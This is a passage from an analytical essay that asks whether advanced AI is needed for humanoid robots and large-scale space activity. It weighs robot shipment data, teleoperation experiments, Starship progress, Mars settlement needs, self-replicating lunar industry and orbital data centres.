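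The analogy fails where the missing input was an idea. ENIAC could not have come up with Charney's simplification or the two-stage bomb. Advanced AI might have, and recent AI proofs in mathematics make that easier to believe. The rule about numbers of people does not help here, because people cannot divide an idea among themselves as they can a calculation. Los Alamos increased its theoretical staff from 22 to 35 during 1950, but Bethe thought concentrated work on the Super would never have led to the two-stage design. If AI can find such ideas, it is worth much more than the rule implies.

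An AI would also have to choose the right problem. Ulam found his half of the new design while studying ordinary atomic bombs. An AI assigned to the Super that worked only on that might have produced thousands of improvements, none of which would have made it work. Many of AI's best-known results in mathematics answer questions that people had already asked, such as the one Erdős posed in 1946, so they are better evidence that AI can solve problems than that it can choose them.

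Having ideas sooner would also have saved less time than it seems. According to Bethe, nine out of ten of Teller's ideas were useless, and other people had to pick out the good one. Even if an AI had proposed the two-stage design in 1946, Los Alamos would have had to wait at least four years for atomic bombs good enough to set it off.

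## Humanoid robots: control software or hardware

Experts disagree about whether software or hardware is holding back humanoid robots, which are built roughly like a human body. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, can test this because the person stands in for the robot's missing intelligence. If a robot controlled by a skilled operator folds laundry as quickly and reliably as a person does, its body is good enough and better software would make it useful.

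### What humanoid robots did in 2026

Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots between July and September 2026, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) reports these figures from the market research firm Counterpoint. Three Chinese companies, Agibot, Unitree and Ubtech, accounted for about three quarters of the third-quarter total. Companies shipped just over 13,000 in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

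Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. Counterpoint counted 22,000 and another research firm 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance said that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). But shipments clearly grew fast, and by Counterpoint's count they were nearly four times as high as a year earlier.

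Few of these robots do factory work or housework. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that more than 85% of those in use in 2025 were performing, teaching, collecting data or guiding visitors. Counterpoint Research (2026) put entertainment, data collection and research at over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, manufacturing at 13% and warehouses at 5%. TechNode (2026) reported that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70%. The two sets of figures could be consistent if "commercial" includes robots that dance or greet customers. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). A robot that dances at a shop opening can repeat a rehearsed routine and doesn't need to be able to pick up an egg.

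The robots' limits are harder to establish. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts. He has more trust in public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games. The few videos he watched of those games showed some impressive feats and many spectacular failures. The roboticist Benjie Holson has listed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do and a useful humanoid should also manage. They include hanging up a dress shirt that has a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

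### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Lee, whose forecasts for self-sufficient AI differ by decades, also disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards thinking the problem is control software rather than hardware, and she thinks software also held back self-driving cars. She argues that if AI could control today's robot bodies well, it would soon have many to control, because production is growing. The question would then be how many robots a given job requires.

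Lee raises two objections about robot bodies. The first is that robot hands are far worse than human ones. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up something fragile is hard because it requires exactly the right amount of force. The second is that robots wear out. He compares the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a hypothetical million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Even after someone builds a prototype with every human ability, he expects that producing 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years.

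Lee also thinks simpler machines will usually outcompete humanoids. A robot bolted to the floor, with a person bringing it boxes of parts, may do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid. He therefore expects people and robots to remain complements for a long time.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about robots than their forecasts suggest. Lee accepts that very cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might have to redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra asks whether engineers could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If not, more factories wouldn't help until someone had a better idea.

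Their forecasts also differ for reasons unrelated to humanoids. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI far beyond human ability would direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop, and gives a 10–20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. So someone could agree with Cotra about robot control software and still reject her ten-year forecast.

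Samuel Langley's aeroplane had a superb engine but poor controls. Robot makers could repeat his mistake by perfecting whichever part is not holding them back.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

Much of the recent progress in controlling robots comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes one developed by the company Physical Intelligence.

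They began with a model that had already learned from images and text, so it could recognise a mug before it had ever controlled a robot. People then teleoperated robots through many tasks while computers recorded the camera images, the positions of the joints and the operators' commands. In training, the model sees part of a recording and has to predict what the operator did next. In simplified notation, training adjusts the model to maximise the average of:

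log P(operator's next commands | recent images, joint positions, instruction)

The score rises when the model gives a higher probability to the commands the operator used. On most of Physical Intelligence's robots, π0.7 predicts one second of movement at a time, as 50 commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then makes a new prediction from fresh images, so the robot can respond if, for instance, a towel slips.

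If some operators fold a shirt carefully and others carelessly, a model trained to copy them may learn an average of the two methods that works badly. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, which lets the model learn even from failures. When they run the model, they ask for top quality, no mistakes and a fairly high speed. As they added poorer recordings of laundry folding, a model trained with labels kept improving, while one trained without them could get worse.

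π0.7 can fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso without extra training for each task. On tasks that appeared in its training data, it often succeeds more than 90% of the time. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. It could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer when someone simply asked it to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used such spoken instructions to train a second model that gives the instructions itself, which worked about as well as the human coach.

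The experiments used robot arms with two-finger grippers, some fixed in place and some on wheels, so they don't show how the model would control a walking humanoid. Ai and colleagues say they cannot be sure which tasks were new to the model, because their training data covers so many activities.

Even a 90% success rate is low for a home. A robot that did 20 chores a day would fail at two of them, while at 99.99% it would fail about once every 500 days. Lee recalls that ten years ago the self-driving car company Waymo had software that handled 99% of cases correctly, and that predicting how long the remaining improvement would take proved very hard.

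Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models also turn images and instructions into movements. The company's videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings encouraged Cotra, who says she would move her forecast to a later date if this technology stagnated over the next few years.

Better robot software does not have to be advanced AI. π0.7 has about five billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards, and it is not designed to do research. If software is the bottleneck, a specialised model like this might remove it before AI can do most skilled intellectual work. Advanced AI could still help by inventing better training methods or designing better robot hands.

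### The data gap

Language models learned from books and websites that people had already written, whereas robot developers have to record most of their data themselves. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the lack of comparable data for robots a 100,000-year data gap.

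The figure is easy to reproduce. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, so 12 trillion words would take about 95,000 years.

Robots can collect data in parallel. If 50,000 of them each recorded eight hours of activity a day, they would gather about 16,700 years of recordings annually and reach 100,000 years in six years. But an hour of robot movement may be worth more or less than an hour of reading, and a model would learn very little from 50,000 robots folding the same towel. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

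Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so they can collect data while earning money. Some companies already buy humanoids mainly to produce data. These purchases accounted for 22% of sales revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. They support the view that technologies advance together, since robots that are not yet very useful are helping to produce the software that could make them useful.

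### Touch and hands

Tesla and Figure, two American makers of humanoids, plan to train their robots largely on videos of people using their hands. More videos will not help if they leave out information the robots need. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands to factories, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the videos leave out touch. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

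Teleoperation often has the same gap, because operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Holson adds that operators can do little more with a robot's fingers than open and close them, and that the robots in the videos he has seen seem accurate only to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel, which also takes little force, so success with towels is weak evidence that a robot could tighten a small screw.

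Brooks disputes the reply that AI learned speech and images from raw data without such careful preparation. Engineers who built speech recognition systems divided the sound into short slices and separated its frequencies, drawing on decades of telephone research into what listeners need to hear. The models learned well partly because people had given them the right information. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, and Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over manual jobs within decades.

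π0.7 is some evidence against the strongest form of this argument. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, with no separate sense of touch, yet it can peel a cucumber and lock the coffee holder into an espresso machine. It may detect some force indirectly, since an arm that pushes against something stops short of where it was told to go. Other sensors might also make up for poor touch, as laser scanners help self-driving cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because he now sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to persuade investors who preferred humanoids.

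Brooks's point about hardware is harder to answer. The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Newman reports that a human hand can bend and turn in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can move in 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a single fingertip, but the sensors do not survive heavy use. No robot hand yet combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human hand.

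Other items on Newman's list are mostly problems of thinking. A robot has to pick out one object in a cluttered cupboard and work out where to hold it. It has to plan a job such as plumbing a bathroom, and change the plan if a bolt is stuck or a child runs in. It also needs background knowledge to tell whether a nursing-home resident with a hitch in their step always walks that way or is about to fall. Advanced AI would probably help a great deal with these problems. It would do less for a humanoid's strength and battery life, though designers can ease both problems by replacing legs with wheels if the robot never has to climb stairs.

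### Putting a person in control

The most useful comparison of human hands with teleoperated robots comes from *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which timed people on ten household tasks. They did each task 40 times with their own hands and 40 times with each of four systems for controlling a pair of robot arms. The arms had two-finger grippers for some tasks and five-fingered hands for others. The table shows average times in seconds for six of the tasks, with the slowest and the fastest of the four systems.

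| Task | Human hands | Robot, virtual reality controls | Robot, controls with learned guidance | Slowdown with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 | 234 | 157 | 7.1 times |
| Take out and uncap a pen | 7 | 52 | 31 | 4.4 times |
| Pour water | 12 | 104 | 78 | 6.5 times |
| Hand over a cup | 8 | 98 | 60 | 7.5 times |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 | 328 | 174 | 9.2 times |
| Scoop rice | 11 | 74 | 41 | 3.7 times |

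Across all ten tasks, people succeeded in 99% of attempts with their own hands, 77% with virtual reality controls, and 98.5% with learned guidance. A program trained on earlier successes and failures provided this guidance by stiffening the controls when the operator was about to do something that often went wrong.

The robot bodies could therefore do these tasks reliably, and most of the failures with virtual reality came from the controls. Success in a teleoperation test shows that a robot's body is good enough for the task, but failure may be due to either a poor body or an operator who can't see, feel or steer well enough.

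Speed is harder to interpret. Even with guidance, the robots took about four to nine times as long as human hands, but some of that delay comes from the interface. The 30 participants in *PUPPET* (2026) finished a task in 69 seconds with a virtual reality system and 95 seconds with a flat-screen one. Practice also affects speed. In an eye-surgery exercise described in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people on their fourth attempt typically took 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by teleoperation, but the gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt.

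Poor touch feedback causes delays and failures. Zhou and colleagues report that operators who could not feel contact often knocked the robot into things hard enough to trigger an emergency stop. Of the three systems without learned guidance, the one that let operators feel forces had a 90% success rate, compared with 82% and 77% for the others.

Communication delay has a similar effect. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot became measurably slower and less accurate once the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. A signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, so an operator on another continent could keep the delay under 200 milliseconds if the cameras and computers were fast. A robot on the Moon controlled from Earth would respond at least 2.6 seconds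 late.

Having the same expert guide a person instead of a robot can separate the robot's limits from those of remote control. *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) reports a test in which 15 volunteers guided either a robot or another person in scanning blood vessels. The total times differed by only 1.8%, and the accuracy was almost the same. Scanning directly was somewhat faster and slightly more accurate. For this task, working remotely reduced performance more than using a robot did. But holding a probe against skin requires much less finger dexterity than buttoning a shirt.

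Physical Intelligence also compared its software, π0.7, with people controlling the same robot. Ten of its most experienced operators folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that they had never used for that task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7, which was trained without recordings of those arms folding laundry. The software roughly matched skilled operators on their first attempts, but they might have done better after a day or two of practice.

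These experiments give Cotra's view some support, because present arms and hands can do many simple household tasks reliably. They also support Lee's doubts about hands, because no one has shown the same machines working at human speed on tasks that require fine finger control. They do not test Lee's point about durability, because trials lasting a few minutes cannot show whether an elbow motor will last a year.

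A slow robot could still be worth having. If it took five times as long as a person but worked 20 hours a day, it would do four hours of human work a day. Teleoperation is less attractive commercially, because an operator who took five times as long would have to earn less than a fifth of the local wage, even if the robot were free. AI control would remove the operator's wage, so software could make some robots profitable without changing their hardware.

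The opposite experiment is to have AI direct people's physical work. Lee thinks AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do at a reasonable cost. If unskilled people could do skilled manual work by following AI instructions, while experts controlling robots remained slow and clumsy, hardware would clearly be the bottleneck. The randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory came close to testing whether AI can guide unskilled people in this way. It found no significant benefit from AI advice, but it used models from mid-2025.

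### Robots without advanced AI

Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, and millions are now in use. Most repeat programmed movements, which works because engineers ensure that each part arrives in the same place and orientation. Industrial robots therefore did not require advanced AI.

People can also redesign the objects that robots handle. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction-cup grippers developed together, so that robots could lift parcels without fingers. Such changes are cheap for a warehouse that handles a million similar parcels, but much harder in a home, where a robot may have to handle a thousand different objects once each.

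The case for humanoids depends on their being able to do work that hasn't been redesigned for robots. Figure's chief executive argues that one humanoid could do millions of tasks that would otherwise require millions of types of robot. AI is much more likely to be a prerequisite for such a general-purpose machine than for robots in general. The more companies can rearrange work to suit simpler robots, the less they will need humanoids.

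### From thousands of robots to millions

Perfect control software would not put a robot in every home at once, because someone would still have to build the robots. In August, Counterpoint Research forecast that companies would ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If production then doubled every year, it would take 11 years to pass 100 million a year, which is slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes annually:

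50,000 × 2^11 = 102.4 million

The date depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth from 50,000 robots in 2026 | Year in which production passes 100 million |
|---|---|
| Fourfold every year, as in early 2026 | 2032 |
| Doubling every year | 2037 |
| 79% a year, which would match IDC's forecast for 2030 | 2040 |
| Doubling every two years | 2048 |

IDC expects shipments of humanoid robots to pass 510,000 in 2030, and Fortune reports another firm's forecast that they could exceed one million a year by the early 2030s. Neither forecast assumes perfect software, which would presumably bring in many more buyers. Without it, growth might slow once theme parks and research laboratories have all the robots they want. Even with unlimited demand, companies would have to build factories and find enough motors, batteries and robotic hands, and a shortage of any of these could limit production.

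This calculation does not rule out Cotra's ten-year forecast, since AI might need far fewer than 100 million robots a year to sustain itself. If production doubled every year, companies would have made about 51 million robots in total by the end of 2035. Lee guesses that an AI running a society through human bodies would need tens of millions of people, so that many robots might be enough if they worked as well as people and kept working.

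The number of robots in service would then depend heavily on how long each one lasts. If each lasted two years, about 38 million would be in service at the end of 2035. If each lasted only a week, as in Lee's example of an elbow motor that grinds down, the number in service would be only about half a million with the same factories.

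## Large-scale space activity: launch, autonomy and demand

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to make large-scale space activity possible, but the obstacles differ between launching satellites cheaply, supporting a family on Mars, building a lunar factory that builds more factories, and running a data centre in orbit. Advanced AI is close to essential for the lunar factory's later growth, whereas the data centre needs AI mainly as a source of demand.

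### Launch

Reusable rockets arrived without advanced AI. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017, before modern large language models existed. Like the Apollo lander's computer, the rocket's computers had to steer faster than a person on the ground could, but they followed algorithms that engineers had written. Falcon 9 is only partly reusable, since it still discards its upper stage on every flight.

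SpaceX designed Starship, its much larger rocket, so that both stages could return and fly again. The first 13 test flights deliberately stopped short of orbit. On 28 September 2026 the fourteenth entered a roughly circular orbit at about 275 kilometres and released 26 Starlink internet satellites (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). One of the upper stage's six engines had shut down on the way up. SpaceX announced that the upper stage would not go to orbit, then changed its mind after finding that the engines it still needed were healthy. SpaceX ended the flight after less than two orbits instead of the planned six.

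Starship's fifteenth flight lifted off on 13 November and released another 26 satellites. About 22.5 hours after launch, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026)). SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but a low-fuel alarm sent it to a splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico (Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026)).

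SpaceX has caught three Starship boosters and reflown two of them, but all three were an older version (Leonard David, *Starship Flight 15*, 2026). It has not yet reflown an upper stage or shown that it can reuse either stage quickly. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants rapid reuse of both stages in 2027 and 10,000 launches a year by 2030, which is more than one an hour.

Trips to the Moon and Mars also require refuelling in orbit. By August, Starship had moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but SpaceX had never tried to move propellant between ships (Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026)). Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants since 1978, but Starship's tankers would have to transfer hundreds of tonnes of methane and oxygen, which boil away unless they are kept very cold. According to Dinner's *Do we know how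 many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (2026), nobody knows how many tanker flights a Moon landing would take, and the plan involves refuelling in two separate orbits.

If a ship bound for Mars needs 1,200 tonnes of propellant and each tanker delivers 100 tonnes, refuelling it would take 12 tanker flights. The 14th and 15th flights were 46 days apart, and at that pace the 12 flights would take about a year and a half, during which much of the propellant might boil away. At one flight a day, they would take less than two weeks. Refuelling therefore depends on quick reuse as well as on pumps and docking equipment.

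AI could help engineers design better engines and find faults in flight data, but SpaceX still learns much by flying. On Starship's 14th flight, it had the booster burn through the liquid oxygen left in its main tank to find the limits of the booster's performance, according to Leonard David (2026) in *SpaceX Report*. For launch, AI looks like an accelerator rather than a prerequisite, and nothing in Starship's public record shows how large its effect has been.

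### What people on Mars would need

Even to transport settlers, Starship "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" (Andrew Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026). Settlers would also need many things that no rocket company makes.

| Need | What people lack today | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | a way to land tens of tonnes; the rover Perseverance weighs only about one | designing and steering landers |
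| Air and fuel for the return | large plants that make oxygen and methane from Martian air and ice | running the plants and finding faults |
| Water | equipment that mines buried ice | finding ice and controlling diggers |
| Power | reactors or solar farms that last through long dust storms | modest help with design |
| Food | farms that work in sealed buildings for years | managing crops and spotting disease |
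| Health | knowledge of life in 38% of Earth's gravity, and protection from radiation | medical advice for a small crew |
| Repairs | workshops that can make most spare parts | diagnosing faults and designing parts |
| Money | someone willing to pay for decades | lower costs, or a richer economy at home |

Oxygen production on Mars has been tested only at a small scale. An instrument on the Perseverance rover made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere 16 times between 2021 and 2023, producing 122 grams in all. A person breathes about 840 grams a day, so this would last one person about three and a half hours. The chemistry works, and what remains is to build a plant thousands of times larger that runs for years without breaking.

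Testing such a plant on Mars is slow because Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey only about every 26 months. If engineers need five versions, and each depends on how the last one performed on Mars, nearly nine years will pass between the first launch and the fifth (4 × 26 = 104 months). AI that got the design right in two versions would cut this to 26 months. It could not shorten the wait between launch opportunities, but engineers with enough money could send several designs at once.

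Some health questions will take even longer to answer. Nobody knows whether a child can grow up healthy in Martian gravity, and doctors could not be sure until one had. Animal experiments would give earlier clues, and AI might learn more from them than people would, but the animals would still need time to grow.

AI would be most valuable to a small settlement. A crew of twelve could not include a surgeon, a dentist, a geologist and a specialist in every machine, whereas a town of 100,000 could. Advanced AI might therefore allow people to live on Mars in smaller numbers, and so sooner. But the settlers themselves could substitute for it, as could experts on Earth when there is time to wait for a reply.

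### Controlling machines from Earth

Settlers or machines in space have to wait for replies from Earth because signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a command at least 2.6 seconds after giving it. Mars is about 55 million to 400 million kilometres away, so the same exchange takes 6 to 44 minutes.

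An operator can cope with a delay by making a small movement and waiting to see the result before making the next one. The table shows the waiting time for a job, such as freeing a jammed wheel, that takes 100 of these movements.

| Place | Distance from Earth | Delay for each movement | Total wait for 100 movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Mars at its closest | 55 million km | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
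| Mars at its farthest | 400 million km | 44 minutes | 3 days |

The signal delay between Earth and the Moon is short enough for remote driving, and Soviet drivers on Earth steered two rovers there in the early 1970s. The delay to Mars is much longer, so controllers usually send a rover a plan for the day and let its computer steer around rocks. This works for exploration, where an afternoon's delay does little harm, but it would not work for fixing a burst oxygen pipe or for construction in which one machine has to hold a beam while another bolts it down.

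People near Mars could still control the machines. An operator on its moon Phobos, which orbits about 6,000 kilometres above the surface, would face a delay of about 0.04 seconds whenever the site was in view. Settlers could also run robots from indoors. Mars is too far away for quick work to be teleoperated from Earth, so that work needs either AI on the machines or people nearby. Keeping people nearby requires most of the items in the settlement table, so robots that can work alone would probably be much cheaper.

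### An industry that builds itself

Shipping a whole industry to the Moon would be extremely expensive, so engineers have long wondered whether a small set of machines could build the rest from lunar soil. In 1980 a NASA summer study described a lunar factory of about 100 tonnes that would make a complete copy of itself, and the copies would make more copies. The first factory would already have been a large installation, with 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots, warehouses and a central computer.

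*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), which uses a model from 2012, proposes starting with machines that cannot copy themselves. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and consists of a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. These machines build a cruder, heavier second generation out of poor alloys, and later generations gradually improve. The paper compares this to starting with machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present in a few decades, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

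| Generation | Main advance | Electronics | Control of the robots | Robot ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gases, water, crude alloys, solar cells | complete machines from Earth | people, on Earth or nearby | insect-like |
| 2 | greater output, then plastics and rubber | mostly from Earth | people | lizard-like |
| 3 | larger plants, simple fabrics | local circuit boards, imported chips | people, with trials of autonomy | lizard-like |
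| 4 | advanced materials | local machines for making chips | robots under close supervision | mouse-like |
| 5 | large-scale production | local chips | robots under loose supervision | mouse-like |
| 6 | exports to the asteroid belt | everything local | robots almost alone | monkey-like |
| Later | industry across the solar system | factories in many places | robots alone | human-like |

The animal names come from the roboticist Hans Moravec. An insect-like robot gives fixed responses to what its sensors detect. A lizard-like one recognises what objects are for, and a mouse-like one learns from success and failure. A monkey-like robot keeps a model of the world, including what others intend to do, while a human-like one can reason abstractly and handle the unexpected. Metzger and colleagues say the industry needs only mouse-like robots by the time it can support itself on the Moon.

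In the model, production at half speed requires 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth and ends with 156 tonnes of machines and 60 humanoid robots. Production at full speed requires 41 tonnes and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of machines and 100,000 robots. Landing one tonne near the Moon's poles takes roughly four tonnes in low Earth orbit, so the full-speed case would need about 164 tonnes in orbit. If Starship can carry 100 tonnes, as SpaceX intends, two cargo loads would be enough, and launch would no longer be what limits this industry.

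#### What sets the pace in the model

The model's growth depends heavily on how fast the machines can make parts. Eight printers that each produce half a kilogram an hour, and have power 70% of the time, make about 24.5 tonnes a year:

8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 8,766 hours ≈ 24,500 kg

The second generation weighs about 19 tonnes, 2.5 times as much as the first, because its materials are poor, so the first generation needs around nine months to make it. But commercial printers at the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At 0.10, the same job would take nearly four years, and Metzger and colleagues thought such slow printers might need up to ten years for each generation. They suggest printing moulds and then casting parts, which is much faster. If sunlight provides power 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth of the size.

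Slow robots would hinder this industry but not prevent it, provided they could eventually do each job. If they took three times as long to assemble each machine, the equipment needed from Earth would rise from 41 tonnes to about 83. Alternatively, planners could keep the mass down and accept a delay of six to eight years.

People could also operate the robots for a long time. One robot working around the clock needs about 4.2 operators working 40-hour weeks (168 ÷ 40). The smaller industry's 60 robots would need about 250 people on Earth, which is easily achievable. The larger industry's 100,000 robots would need 420,000, comparable to the workforce of a very large company. If each robot needed a person only a tenth of the time, 42,000 would be enough.

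But Metzger and colleagues expect the industry to triple its energy use every year once it supports itself. If the number of robots also tripled each year, 100,000 robots would become 24 million in five years, and they would need 102 million operators. Autonomy therefore speeds up the industry's development at first, then becomes a prerequisite for growth at that rate. It becomes a prerequisite sooner in the asteroid belt, where sending a signal and getting a reply can take an hour.

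#### The chips and the animals

If the industry then tripled every year, it would use more energy than the United States within 11 years and a million times as much about 12 years later. These figures follow from assuming uninterrupted exponential growth, and they are very little evidence that it would happen.

The need for computer chips is the most likely thing to interrupt this growth. If the 40,000-tonne industry could make 99% of its own mass but had to import the last 1% from Earth, the imports would come to 400 tonnes, nearly ten times the mass of all the equipment in the full-speed plan. After five years of tripling annually, they would reach about 97,000 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues therefore want chip factories on the Moon by the fifth generation. They expect robots to build the necessary machines as easily as people do on Earth. Lee's point about the specialists in Taiwan, whose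 knowledge is in no textbook, applies even more strongly on the Moon. The plan does allow old-fashioned chips, which are easier to make.

Cheap launch could postpone this problem. At the $10,000 per kilogram that was typical when the team wrote, putting a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon would have cost $4 billion in launches to low Earth orbit alone. At $1,500 per kilogram, it would cost $600 million. In this plan, the cheaper launch becomes, the longer a lunar industry can import chips and parts that take skill to make, and the less it needs intelligent robots early on.

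AI has advanced in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. He expected robots to reach the mouse level by 2030, the monkey level by 2040 and the human level by 2050, with abstract reasoning coming last. An AI model has already disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946, while robots still struggle with a shirt sleeve. A lunar industry in the 2030s might therefore have software that is excellent at engineering but robots with only basic manual skills. That would suit the early generations fairly well, since people or AI on Earth could do the planning and the robots would only need to carry out simple steps reliably.

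The estimate also leaves out the cost of developing this equipment and paying the operators. At that time NASA had field-tested only basic systems for extracting oxygen from soil. Engineers would have to adapt those systems, and refineries and printers that exist only on Earth, to survive lunar dust for years. Advanced AI might greatly speed up that work, but space agencies still lack tested machines, and a well-funded one could start making them with the AI it has.

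### From the Moon to other galaxies

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong and the futurist Anders Sandberg applied the idea of self-expanding industry on a much larger scale. In their scheme, machines dismantle the planet Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so most of the work takes a few decades. The machines then launch probes towards other galaxies, where each probe builds copies of itself. The title refers to their estimate that the launches would need about six hours of the Sun's energy output. The probes could reach over 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and about four billion at 99% of the speed of light.

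NASA's 1980 factory would copy itself on the Moon, where it could exchange signals with people on Earth in a few seconds, and Metzger's machines would have human help for their first several generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would have no human help. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years from Earth, so a probe that asked Earth for instructions on arrival would wait about five million years for the reply. It would have to find materials, repair itself and handle unexpected problems on its own.

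Advanced AI is a prerequisite for this plan, unless people could keep a society alive on a ship for millions of years. But this is nearly true by definition, because the plan relies on machines that mine, build and copy themselves without people, and such machines are very close to what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. The calculation is more useful as an estimate of energy. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, the plan would take so little energy compared with the Sun's output that a civilisation with such machines would have enough for the journey.

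### AI as a customer for rockets

AI developers might also pay for large-scale space activity long before AI can run it. In late November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites that work as data centres. This was the country's first such authorisation, according to Leonard David's *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation* (2026). The FCC argued that the project would advance American leadership in space and AI and help meet growing demand for computing. SpaceX's current Starlink network, the largest ever, has about 11,000 satellites.

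The licence is little evidence that SpaceX can build the constellation. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that the first deadline is in 2033 and that the FCC required neither a bond nor an environmental review. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of chips. He discloses that he used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's application, so his verdict deserves some caution, but most of the limits he names are easy to check with arithmetic.

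The first argument for computing in orbit is the supply of electricity. A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets almost constant sunlight, at about 1,360 watts per square metre, roughly five times the average at a sunny place on the ground. It needs no batteries for the night, no land and no grid connection. A developer that could not get enough electricity on the ground, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, might pay a great deal for power that is available sooner.

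#### Launches

Canales considers what it would take to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year. If each satellite uses 150 kilowatts, the number of satellites is:

100,000,000 kW ÷ 150 kW ≈ 670,000 a year

At that rate SpaceX would use up its licence for a million satellites in 18 months. Nobody outside the company knows how much each satellite will weigh, though SpaceX's artwork gives its size as 75 by 30 metres (Wicho, 2026, *SpaceX y el millón de satélites Starmind que no verán nuestros ojos*). The number of launches depends on how many satellites fit in a Starship. Regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year.

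| Satellites per launch | Launches a year for 100 gigawatts | Power that 145 launches could add |
|---|---|---|
| 26, as with Starlink in 2026 | 25,600 | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 50 | 13,300 | 1.1 gigawatts |
| 100 | 6,700 | 2.2 gigawatts |

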